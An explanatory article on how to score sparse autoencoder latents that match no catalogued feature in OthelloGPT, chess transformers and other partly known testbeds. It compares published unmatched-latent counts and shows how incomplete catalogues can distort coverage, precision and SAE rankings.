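# Sparse autoencoder latents that match no known feature: how to score them in board-game models and other partly known testbeds

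## What is a partly known testbed, and when does a latent match nothing?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one thing a person can name. Checking this in a language model is hard because nobody has a list of what the model represents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe the lack of such a list as a key obstacle to building better SAEs.

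Models trained on board-game transcripts ease the difficulty because a program can compute the board after every move. A researcher can then check whether a latent fires exactly when, say, White has a disc on C4. Many latents pass such a test for some property, but many others fail it for every property on the researcher's list. People still disagree about what those other latents are and how a score should treat them.

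### A model that receives only moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board whose four centre squares start filled. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs flip to that colour. A player with no such move loses the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins. A game lasts at most 60 moves. A filled square never becomes empty again, but the disc on it can change colour many times.

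Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each playable square, and its main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. The input did not include the rules or the board's geometry, or even indicate that a board exists. The trained model, OthelloGPT, has eight layers. At each move it carries a vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds. Its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot account for this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still erred just 0.02% of the time. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*,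 used a stricter measure, the total probability that OthelloGPT puts on illegal moves, and found that it rises during the game, to 7.1% near the end.

Legal play suggests that the model keeps track of the board, and researchers can check this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a known fact off a network's activations; a linear probe may use only weighted sums of them. When Li and colleagues trained linear probes to label each square black, white or empty, the probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while a more flexible nonlinear probe got the error down to 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, and the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as high as 99.6%.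 *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% with the same relabelling. This matters for SAEs because the first list of properties was sensible but still slightly wrong for this model.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. So Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along a probe's direction, for example from "yours" towards "mine" on one square, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.7 without the push. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also checks whether the model holds other copies of the information. Its probe was 99.4% accurate, but after the experimenters deleted the probe's directions and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three labels.

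Still, the board does not account for everything the model computes. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that it uses shortcuts. Cao and colleagues also cite work showing that a version trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Telling three labels apart takes two directions per square, so the contents of 64 squares occupy at most 128 of the 512 dimensions, and a list of square contents does not describe whatever the other dimensions carry.

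*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model of this kind, a chess network with the same architecture as OthelloGPT, trained on 16 million human games in ordinary chess notation. The network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can also recover the board state from its activations.

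### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A probe needs labels, and an SAE does without them. Write *x* for one activation vector. The standard SAE has an encoder, which computes the activations of the latents, and a decoder, which rebuilds *x* from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

For each latent *i* the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, and the function ReLU turns any negative result into zero. What remains, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)*, is the latent's activation. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction *d<sub>i</sub>* by that activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to make a sum of two terms small:

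$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity so that most latents stay at zero on most inputs, and λ sets the balance between them. Other designs achieve sparsity with a learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) or by keeping only the *k* largest activations (TopK). Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on the 512-dimensional output of the sixth layer, which gives 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions.

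The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has a term for reconstruction error and a term for sparsity, and neither is defined using squares or pieces. If a latent fires for a knight on f3, that is because its direction helped reconstruct the activations with few active latents. A direction can do that without representing any feature on a list of known features.

Some latents also match nothing simply because they never fire, and it makes sense to leave these dead latents out of the count. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on each layer of a model for 6×6 Othello. The last layer had 5,156 live latents, and every earlier layer had fewer than 1,000.

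### Between a complete list and no list

Researchers can get a complete list of features by making the data themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, switch on about 34 at a time, and train SAEs on the sums. They know every planted feature and when it was active, so they can score each latent exactly. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only on synthetic models. Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three SAE designs captured 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features.

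Language models lie at the far end, with no list of known features. Karvonen and colleagues place board-game models in between. These can fairly be called partly known testbeds, because a program can compute some of the properties that the model may represent, but nobody can show that it computes all of them. Latents that match no known feature are therefore a particular puzzle in these models. On synthetic data such a latent cannot be a discovery, because the list of planted features is complete, and in a language model there is no list to compare it with.

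### Catalogues and matching rules

To call a latent matched or unmatched, a researcher first needs a catalogue, a list of properties that a program can check for every position. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues list each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, 768 properties in all, and add a set of strategic properties such as pins. For Othello, they list a black or a white disc on each square, 128 properties in all. Zhang's catalogue for the smaller board has about 700 entries and goes well beyond the current position, including which discs the last move flipped, what the six previous moves were, and how many moves are legal. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 93 concepts for a chess transformer.

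The other is a matching rule, a statistic with a threshold. The rule is necessary because every latent has a best match in any catalogue, however poor that match may be. Most rules treat the latent as a detector that is either on or off and count its mistakes:

- **Precision** is the share of the latent's firings on which the property holds.
- **Recall** is the share of the property's occurrences on which the latent fires.
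- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only if both are.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the strength of the activation and needs no on-off cut. It is the probability that a randomly chosen position with the property gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen position without it, so 0.5 is chance.

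Suppose a latent fires on 100 positions in the test games, and 90 of them have an enemy disc on C4. The test games contain 300 positions with an enemy disc there. The latent's precision is 90/100, or 0.90, its recall is 90/300, or 0.30, and its F1 is 0.45. It counts as a matched latent, a detector of enemy discs on C4, if the rule requires precision of at least 0.90, but as unmatched if the rule requires an F1 of at least 0.50. If the test set has 1,000 positions, the AUROC is about 0.64, not far above chance, because the latent doesn't fire on 210 of the 300 positions with an enemy disc on C4.

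Small choices within a rule also matter. Karvonen and colleagues count a latent as "on" only when it exceeds some fraction of its maximum activation, and they try several fractions. Suppose a higher cut leaves the latent above with 60 firings, 58 of them correct. Its precision is now 0.97, which meets the 0.95 they require when they rebuild the board from latents, but its F1 has dropped to 0.32. They chose precision for board reconstruction because they assumed that an interpretable latent may fire for a whole configuration of pieces. Such a latent has high precision for each piece in the configuration but doesn't fire most other times that piece is on the same square. Their coverage score uses F1 instead.

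Zhang's rule is also more permissive because it fits a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on catalogue entries, to predict when the latent fires, and uses the tree's F1 as the score. A latent for "enemy disc on C4 and own disc on C5" can score perfectly under this rule, though it might fail any rule that tests one property at a time.

### What "unmatched" means

An unmatched latent is a live latent that passes the matching rule for no property in the catalogue. There are three broad explanations for one:

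- **Error.** The SAE has learned a direction that helps it rebuild activations but corresponds to nothing the model represents.
- **Combination.** The latent fires for a conjunction, or some other logical combination, of properties that the catalogue lists only singly.
- **Missing entry.** The latent detects a property that the model does represent and that the researcher left off the list.

The label alone does not favour any of them. It depends on the catalogue and the matching rule as well as the latent, so changing either the catalogue or the rule can remove the label without changing the latent. One latent in the first layer of Zhang's model fires until someone plays on a certain square, and it matches an entry in Zhang's catalogue with an F1 of 1.000. The Othello catalogue of Karvonen and colleagues lists discs but not empty squares, so a latent of the same kind would have no entry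 to match there. Karvonen and colleagues also report that many of their latents track ordinary surface features of the input, such as the presence of certain tokens, and they acknowledge that their chosen properties may omit relevant ones.

For the same reason, "unmatched" and "uninterpretable" mean different things. An early student project on OthelloGPT, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, examined the boards that activated each latent most and reported that many of the latents made no sense. That judgement rests on what people could recognise by eye, and it can disagree with the formal test. A person may spot a pattern that no catalogue contains, and a decision tree ten questions deep may fit a latent that nobody would claim to understand.

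Whether a latent matches a known feature can depend on both the catalogue of features and the scoring rule. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Linear probes detected these flips with an F1 of up to 97%, and edits along the probe's direction changed the predicted moves roughly as expected. A latent might fire whenever the last move flipped the disc on C4. That disc now belongs to the player who just moved, so unless a turn was skipped, it is an enemy disc for the player to move. If the catalogue lists only square contents, the latent has almost perfect precision for "enemy disc on C4" but low recall. It would therefore be unmatched under an F1 rule but matched under a precision rule, with a label that leaves out the flip. It would be labelled correctly with Zhang's catalogue, which includes flips.

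Even with the same catalogue and statistic, changing the threshold can change whether a large share of latents count as matched. In the last layer of Zhang's model, 280 of the 4,108 SAE latents analysed in the thesis have an F1 above 0.99, and 1,777 have an F1 above 0.90.

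## How many latents go unmatched, and what does the number depend on?

Published counts imply that between half and 99% of SAE latents go unmatched, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people count. In an early count from 2024, Robert Huben (cited in some papers as Robert Aizi) trained a model of OthelloGPT's size on 640,000 random games, then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on its layer 6. The catalogue of known features had 192 entries, because each of the 64 squares can be empty, the player's own or the enemy's. A latent matched an entry if it classified that entry with an AUROC above 0.9.

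Linear probes passed that test for 180 of the 192 properties, failing only on the four centre squares. The SAE had a passing latent for 9 of the properties. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is easy because a square is empty until someone plays there. The best latent for the colour of a disc reached 0.86 on a corner square, where discs never flip, and the best away from the corners reached 0.828. Huben concluded that the vast majority of the latents do not classify the current board.

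The well-known figure of 9 out of 180 is the share of properties that had a matching latent. Only 9 of the SAE's 1,024 latents matched a property, so about 99% were unmatched. Even if each of the 180 properties had had its own latent, 844 latents, or 82%, would still have matched nothing in the catalogue.

The experiment had weaknesses. Huben's model chose illegal moves 5% of the time, against 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT, and even the probes got 10% of squares wrong. The SAE had tied weights, so each latent used the same direction to read the activations and to rebuild them. About 122 latents were active at once, which Huben accepted because representing each square's contents with its own latent would already require 64. When Huben untied the weights and tried earlier layers, as readers had suggested, the count rose to 33 of 180. The weak model is probably not the main reason for the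 low count, because another team that trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT reported very similar results.

### Zhang's count

Zhang's thesis, published in March 2026, has counts for every layer of the 6×6 Othello model, which has six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. When *k* moves are legal, an average of 99.62% of the model's top *k* predictions are legal. Zhang trained an SAE and a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict the output of the layer's MLP sublayer (the part that processes each position in the sequence separately) from its input. Each of the twelve dictionaries had 8,192 latents. Zhang trained them to preserve the model's next-move predictions, without a separate term for reconstruction error. Inserting any one of them into the model changed legal-move accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

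Square contents make up only 144 of the roughly 700 entries in Zhang's catalogue, and the decision trees also let a latent match through a combination of entries. These are the counts for the SAEs:

| Layer | Live latents | Analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.95 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 627 | 617 | 221 | 308 | 310 |
| 1 | 948 | 714 | 201 | 416 | 436 |
| 2 | 922 | 663 | 137 | 355 | 423 |
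| 3 | 532 | 351 | 54 | 179 | 223 |
| 4 | 730 | 460 | 47 | 208 | 272 |
| 5 | 5,156 | 4,108 | 280 | 1,237 | 1,777 |
| All | 8,915 | 6,913 | 940 | 2,703 | 3,441 |

Of the 6,913 latents analysed, 940 pass at a threshold of 0.99, so 86% are unmatched. At 0.90, the threshold below which Zhang calls a latent "not interpretable", 3,441 pass and 50% are unmatched.

The thesis also contains a much lower figure. Zhang fitted a random forest (100 trees that vote) to each latent and compared it with the single tree. A latent is "Simple" if both reach an F1 above 0.90, and "Feature Insufficient" if neither does. Zhang classes 70.3% of SAE latents as Simple and 20.0% as Feature Insufficient. For transcoders, the shares are 70.9% and 13.1%. The 20.0% could be read as the share of SAE latents that the catalogue cannot explain.

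But the 70.3% Simple share does not fit the table. Every Simple latent has a tree with an F1 above 0.90, so the Simple share cannot exceed the 49.8% of latents that pass at 0.90. The two analyses cover almost the same number of latents, 6,932 and 6,913, so a different selection cannot account for a gap of more than 1,400. The gap is wider in layers 0 to 4 (85.4% Simple against 59.3% in the table) and small for transcoders (70.9% against 66.7%). Zhang calls the score behind the Simple class "generalization F1", so it may come from another sample of positions, but he does not reconcile the numbers. The counts in the table are safer to use because anyone can add them up and check the percentages. The 20.0% is not a reliable figure for the unmatched share until someone explains the difference.

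### The threshold can reverse a comparison

Zhang's main finding about depth is that latents get harder to explain in later layers. The share of SAE latents with an F1 above 0.99 falls from 35.8% in layer 0 to 6.8% in layer 5, and for transcoders it falls from 58.1% to 1.8%. Turning Zhang's counts into unmatched shares at two thresholds shows how much this depends on the choice of 0.99:

| Layer | SAE, unmatched at 0.99 | SAE, unmatched at 0.90 | Transcoder, unmatched at 0.99 | Transcoder, unmatched at 0.90 |
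|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 49.8% | 41.9% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 38.9% | 83.3% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 36.2% | 89.6% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 84.6% | 36.5% | 95.1% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 40.9% | 95.9% | 42.4% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 56.7% | 98.2% | 29.2% |
| All | 86.4% | 50.2% | 92.8% | 33.3% |

At 0.99 the unmatched share rises with every layer. At 0.90 the SAE share falls between layers 0 and 2 and rises again only towards the end, while the transcoder share is highest in layer 3 and lower in layer 5 than in layer 2. Over all layers, SAEs have fewer unmatched latents than transcoders at 0.99 but more at 0.90.

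Layer 0 of the SAE is also unusual because its unmatched share hardly depends on where the threshold is set between 0.90 and 0.95. About half its latents match well, and the rest score far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 87 matched latents, and lowering it again to 0.90 adds only 2. In layer 5, the step from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 540.

Zhang writes that most of the layer 5 transcoder latents that match at 0.90 do so through deep, complicated trees that people cannot really understand. A lower threshold therefore reduces the number of unmatched latents without giving the newly matched ones usable names.

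The number of unmatched latents also depends on how positions are sampled. Zhang drew balanced sets of positions where the latent fires and positions where it does not. If the positions used for scoring have the same balance, as Zhang's description suggests, the F1 scores overstate how well rare latents are matched. For example, if a latent fires on 1% of positions, and a tree correctly predicts 95% of the firings but also predicts a firing on 5% of the other positions, the tree's F1 on a balanced sample is 0.95. Over all positions, false alarms outnumber correct predictions by about five to one, and the F1 is 0.28. An F1 threshold of 0.90 is therefore much more lenient on balanced data than on whole games.

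AUROC thresholds vary just as widely. In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on an eight-layer OthelloGPT and counted a latent as detecting a square's contents if its AUROC exceeded 0.7. Huben's latent with an AUROC of 0.828 would match by that standard, but not by Huben's own threshold of 0.9. The share of unmatched latents can't be calculated from Du and colleagues' results, because they kept the top 50 latents from each of ten SAEs and counted which squares appeared among them.

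If the threshold for a match is too low, latents can pass it even when the model has learned nothing about the game, particularly when a dictionary has thousands of latents to choose from. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of OthelloGPT with random weights. For each disc property, they took the best F1 that any latent reached, and the average was 0.27, compared with 0.52 for the trained model. In chess, the averages were 0.11 for the random model and 0.48 for the trained one.

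### The layer matters through the catalogue

Huben found the most matches in layers 2 and 3, while Zhang, at 0.99, found the largest matched share in layer 0. Huben's catalogue covered only square contents. Zhang's also included recent moves, which early layers carry a lot of information about, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading. The team trained a smaller OthelloGPT, with six layers and 128 dimensions, and fitted a dictionary of 1,024 latents to the output of each attention and MLP sublayer. In the first layer they found many latents for the current move, such as "current move at c-1", sometimes with the direction of the flip. Latents for own and enemy discs appeared mainly in the middle layers. In the last layer, the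 attention dictionary had many latents for empty squares and the MLP dictionary had many for legal moves. A catalogue of disc colours alone would leave most of the latents they describe in the first and last layers unmatched.

He and colleagues also say that they found all the types of feature that earlier probing work had found. This is compatible with the 9 out of 180 result, because a type counts as found once some latents of that type turn up, even if most squares have none. They don't report what share of latents matched a feature, and they interpreted each latent from statistics of the 2,048 positions that activated it most, without a fixed threshold.

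Du and colleagues added a property that other catalogues lack, which is whether a disc is stable. A disc is stable if nobody can flip it for the rest of the game. Latents with an AUROC above 0.8 for stability were concentrated in layers 2 to 4 of the model's eight layers, and the latents that met this threshold varied between two training runs. So even the layer that looks best depends on which properties the catalogue contains.

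It seems clear that a longer catalogue can only lower the unmatched share if the matching rule and the latents stay the same. It is harder to say by how much. One latent in Zhang's layer 1 transcoder fires near the end of the game, and the condition "at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves" fits it with an F1 of 0.959. A catalogue of single squares would almost certainly miss it. But new entries do little when they overlap with old ones. Huben also tested whether latents detected legal moves, and several scored fairly well. On inspection, they detected empty squares, and they scored well because every legal move is on an empty square. None of these researchers reports the unmatched share of one SAE under both a short and a long catalogue, which would measure the effect directly.

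### Width and sparsity

A high unmatched share doesn't necessarily mean an SAE is bad, because a wider dictionary can be better and still have a larger unmatched share. When Karvonen and colleagues doubled the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192, older measures of quality barely changed, but coverage and board reconstruction both improved. If exactly one latent matched each of the 128 entries in their Othello catalogue, 96.9% of the narrower dictionary would be unmatched and 98.4% of the wider one. Real SAEs can have lower unmatched shares, since several latents may match the same entry and training may leave many of the extra latents dead.

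Zhang's results cannot isolate the effect of width, because every dictionary had 8,192 latents. The number of live latents varied almost tenfold, from 532 to 5,156, but sparsity varied too. In layers 0 to 4, between 23 and 45 latents were active on an average position. In layer 5, 256 were active, which is twice the number of dimensions in the activations and barely sparse. Layer 5 also supplies 59% of all the latents analysed. Without it, the unmatched share at 0.90 is 41% instead of 50%.

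He and colleagues had a similar problem in their later MLP layers, where the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions, 128. They attribute this largely to Othello, in which many facts about the board are true at once, but they suspect their own training also contributed. About 75% of the latents in each dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 256 live ones. In a late layer with that many live latents, nearly half would be active at any moment, and a latent that fires that often can hardly be a precise detector of anything rare.

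Cao and colleagues show how much the type of SAE matters by itself. At default settings, the average number of active latents ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 across their eight types. They then chose one SAE of each type, all with 8,192 latents on the same layer of the same model, and with between 184 and 260 latents active. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. They do not count unmatched latents, but board reconstruction uses only latents that match some property with 95% precision, so the number of useful matches must differ a great deal between types.

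### Which latents are in the denominator

Zhang's six SAEs have 49,152 latents, of which 8,915 are live. Zhang fitted trees only to latents with at least three positions where they fire and three where they do not, which excluded 2,002 live latents. The same 3,441 latents pass at 0.90 whichever total is used, but unmatched latents make up 50% of the latents analysed, 61% of the live ones, and 93% of all of them.

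The 2,002 latents are live and have passed no test, so strictly they are unmatched. But nobody has tested them, so it would be better to list them separately. The line between dead and live also depends on the amount of data. He et al. call a latent active if it fires at least once in 50,000 inputs, so some of the latents they count as dead could count as live on a larger test set.

Duplicates also distort the count, because one rule can account for many matches. In the layer 2 transcoder, one latent fires when the board is nearly full, with an F1 of 0.993, and Zhang found 29 duplicates of it. If the duplicates score as well as the original, these 30 latents are among the 67 in that layer that pass at 0.99. Counting each rule once would then remove nearly half the matches.

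The other kind of denominator, the number of properties, can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues found that the software for scoring Othello SAEs divides coverage by 192 properties, even though it masks the 64 for empty squares, so only 128 can score above zero. Coverage in their results therefore cannot exceed 0.667. Their best SAEs have an average F1 of about 0.75 over those 128 properties, but dividing by 192 lowers their coverage score to about 0.5.

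Of Zhang's percentages, the share of layer 0 transcoder latents with an F1 above 0.99 depends most on which latents are counted. The 150 latents above that threshold are 58.1% of the 258 analysed, but 27.6% of the layer's 543 live latents. The layer 0 SAE lost only ten latents to the data requirement, so its share barely changes, from 35.8% to 35.2%. The transcoder therefore has a higher share than the SAE among analysed latents but a lower share among all live latents. Some of the transcoder latents left out also affect the model's predictions. When Zhang removed the least active latents one after another, the transcoder needed 291 to keep its accuracy, so at least 33 of them did not have enough data for a tree.

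## How does an incomplete catalogue distort recovery scores?

Researchers who compare SAEs on board-game models often rank them by coverage and board reconstruction, two scores that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, instead of counting unmatched latents. Both scores measure how well the latents account for the properties in the catalogue, so unmatched latents hardly affect them.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

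To compute coverage, Karvonen and colleagues count latent *i* as on in position *x* if its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

For each property *g* in the catalogue *G*, they find the latent that detects it with the highest F1. Coverage is the average of these best scores:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\, \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

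Karvonen and colleagues try ten values of *t*, from 0 to 0.9, and the best is usually 0.2 or lower. In an example from their slides, the best latent for "white pawn on b6" has an F1 of 0.99, the best for "black queen on h7" has 0.23, and the average over all properties is 0.63.

Board reconstruction starts from the latents. On 1,000 training games, the researchers note every property that each latent detects with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its latents is on. They then compare the predicted board $\hat{b}_t(x)$ with the real board *b(x)* and average the F1 over the test positions:

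$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \max_{t}\; F_1(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x))$$

Adam Karvonen, the paper's first author, gives a real example in a blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*. When latent 172 of a chess SAE is active at all, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3 and a 79% chance that a black bishop is on g4. The chance of the bishop rises to 98% when the latent is above half its maximum activation, so it can help place both pieces. A reader asked whether the latent might be tracking a particular opening. The catalogue has no entry for openings, but board reconstruction would credit the latent for the two pieces whether or not it tracks one.

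These are the best scores on board state that Karvonen and colleagues obtained with any SAE, along with two comparisons:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

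Reconstruction is much higher than coverage on the trained models because many latents are precise for a configuration of pieces but do not detect any one piece well. The probes recover nearly all of the board from the activations, so the SAEs lose some of it or spread it over many latents.

Three of the SAE figures are uncertain. An appendix table gives the best chess SAEs lower scores on board state, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Cao and colleagues found that the scoring software divides by 192 properties instead of 128, so the Othello coverage of 0.52 may be too low. If that software produced it, the average over the 128 disc properties is 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above 0.667, the highest score the software can give, so it must come from a different calculation.

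### What an unmatched latent costs

Coverage keeps only the best latent for each property, so adding a latent can never lower it. If the best detector of "white pawn on b6" has an F1 of 0.99, adding a latent with an F1 of 0.10 changes nothing, while adding one with an F1 of 1.00 raises the score. In a ReLU SAE, where new latents do not change the activations of existing ones, adding 5,000 latents with random directions would leave coverage the same or raise it.

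Having too few latents does lower recovery scores. Karvonen mentions a layer 3 chess SAE that scored very poorly and had fewer than 100 live latents, too few for a separate detector for each of 768 piece properties.

An unmatched latent doesn't lower the board reconstruction score either, because the predictions use only latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. Latents that do qualify can lower the score, though. The rule predicts a property when any of its latents is on, so if a property has many latents, the false positives from all of them count against the score.

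An SAE with 8,192 live latents could have a perfect detector for each of the 128 Othello properties and 8,064 latents that correspond to nothing in the model. It would score 1.0 on both of Karvonen and colleagues' measures, the same as an SAE whose other 8,064 latents were all genuine features. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as they do, that people can judge the best SAE method by whether it scores highly on both measures, or to describe board reconstruction as measuring how exhaustively an SAE represents the information in the model.

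The first of these SAEs gets a very different result when the score is averaged over latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this in their synthetic benchmark. They pair each latent with the planted feature with the most similar direction, compute how well the latent detects that feature, and report the mean precision, recall and F1 over all latents. If the 8,064 useless latents each had an F1 of zero and the other 128 each had an F1 of one, the mean F1 would be 128/8,192, or about 0.016.

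This is fair on synthetic data, where the list of features is complete. Averaging over latents also suits the benchmark's recommended SAE width of 4,096, because even a perfect SAE of that width would leave three-quarters of the 16,384 planted features without their own latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead measures how close the nearest latent comes to each planted feature. This resembles coverage, but with a complete list of features.

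Zhang also scores latents, reporting the share with an F1 above 0.90, but uses a catalogue that nobody has shown to be complete. A latent that matches a genuine feature missing from the catalogue therefore counts as an error.

### Precision can put two SAEs in the wrong order

The board-game papers do not appear to work out how large this effect can be, but the arithmetic is short. Earlier, precision described a single latent. The precision of a whole SAE can be defined as the share of its live latents that detect something the model really represents. Suppose an SAE has *D* live latents, of which *m* match the catalogue, *u* detect real features that the catalogue lacks, and *e* are errors, so that *D* = *m* + *u* + *e*. Suppose also, for now, that every match is correct. Then:

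$$\text{measured precision} = \frac{m}{D}, \qquad \text{true precision} = \frac{m+u}{D}$$

The measured figure is too low by *u*/*D*. If *u*/*D* were the same for every SAE, the ranking would survive. But it can differ a great deal, as in this invented example:

| | Live latents | Matched | Real but uncatalogued | Errors | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 | 20% | 80% |
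| SAE B | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 30% | 40% |

SAE B's measured precision is 10 points higher than SAE A's, but its true precision is 40 points lower. The order reverses whenever A's lead in real but uncatalogued latents (50 points here) exceeds B's lead in matched ones. The catalogue alone can't rule out a reversal unless every live latent of the apparent winner matches, because true precision can lie anywhere between the measured value and 100%, and the apparent loser's could be 100%.

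An incomplete catalogue could also distort Zhang's comparison of SAEs and transcoders. At an F1 threshold of 0.90, 49.8% of the SAE latents match a catalogued feature, compared with 66.7% of the transcoder latents. If about 34% of the unmatched SAE latents detected real features missing from the catalogue, and none of the unmatched transcoder latents did, the two would score the same. Nobody knows whether the share of unmatched latents that detect real features differs that much between the two.

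Other fields have studied this problem because their reference lists are incomplete too. Škunca and Dessimoz (2015), in *Phylogenetic Profiling*, predict what genes do from the species that have them. They point out that counting a prediction as false because it is missing from a database biases the results, since biologists may not have recorded that function yet. To check their conclusions, they repeat the analysis on gene products with at least five recorded functions, where gaps should matter less.

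Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the general mathematics. They consider data in which some positive examples have labels and everything else is unlabelled, a mixture of positives and negatives. People often treat the unlabelled examples as negatives when they test a classifier. If a fraction α of the unlabelled examples are really positive, and all the labelled ones are, the true area under the ROC curve is:

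$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \alpha/2}{1-\alpha}$$

For example, if α is 0.2, a measured area of 0.80 corresponds to a true area of 0.875. The correction requires α, which Jain and colleagues estimate with existing algorithms.

Unmatched latents are like the unlabelled examples, and α is the share of them that detect real features. An SAE's true precision is then its measured precision plus α times the share of its latents that are unmatched. In Jain and colleagues' setting, α is the same for every classifier tested on the same data, so correcting the area does not change which classifier comes first. But each SAE produces its own set of unmatched latents and so has its own α, which is 0.75 for SAE A above and 0.14 for SAE B, so a single correction for the catalogue could not put them in the right order.

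The closest published counterpart to this reversal comes from work on knowledge graphs, databases of facts about how things are related. A model fills in missing facts by ranking possible answers to a query, and researchers score it by where the known correct answers rank. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) queried one model for the sports in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test list had two answers, swimming and sailing, and the model ranked both fifth, for a score of 0.20. But the four sports ranked above them were also correct and were missing from the list. After the researchers added the missing answers they had found, the score rose to 0.82.

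To see whether such gaps could reverse a ranking, Yang and colleagues built an artificial family tree for which they knew all 192,532 facts. They removed some facts and scored 18 models on both the full list and the incomplete one. With three-quarters of the facts kept, some saved versions of one model scored higher than a rival on the full list but lower on the incomplete one.

When facts go missing at random, more test queries reduce the risk of ranking two models wrongly. In one of the researchers' calculations, one model recognised about 70% of the true facts and the other recognised 5 percentage points more. Keeping the chance of a wrong ranking below 5% took at least 1,140 queries. For a difference of 1 percentage point, it took 28,500. But if one model is particularly good at finding the facts that are missing, its expected score falls, and more queries do not fix that. Likewise, testing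 SAE A's latents on more games would make the estimate of 20% more precise but would not correct it.

Researchers in knowledge graph completion also have not found a way to know how much is missing. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) still describes the number of missing true facts as unknown.

### Recall depends on the features nobody listed

The recall of a whole SAE is the share of the model's real features for which it has a latent. Suppose the model has *N* real features, and the catalogue lists *K* of them. Let *r<sub>K</sub>* be recall on the catalogue and *r<sub>rest</sub>* be recall on everything else. Then:

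$$\text{true recall} = \frac{K\, r_K + (N-K)\, r_{\text{rest}}}{N}$$

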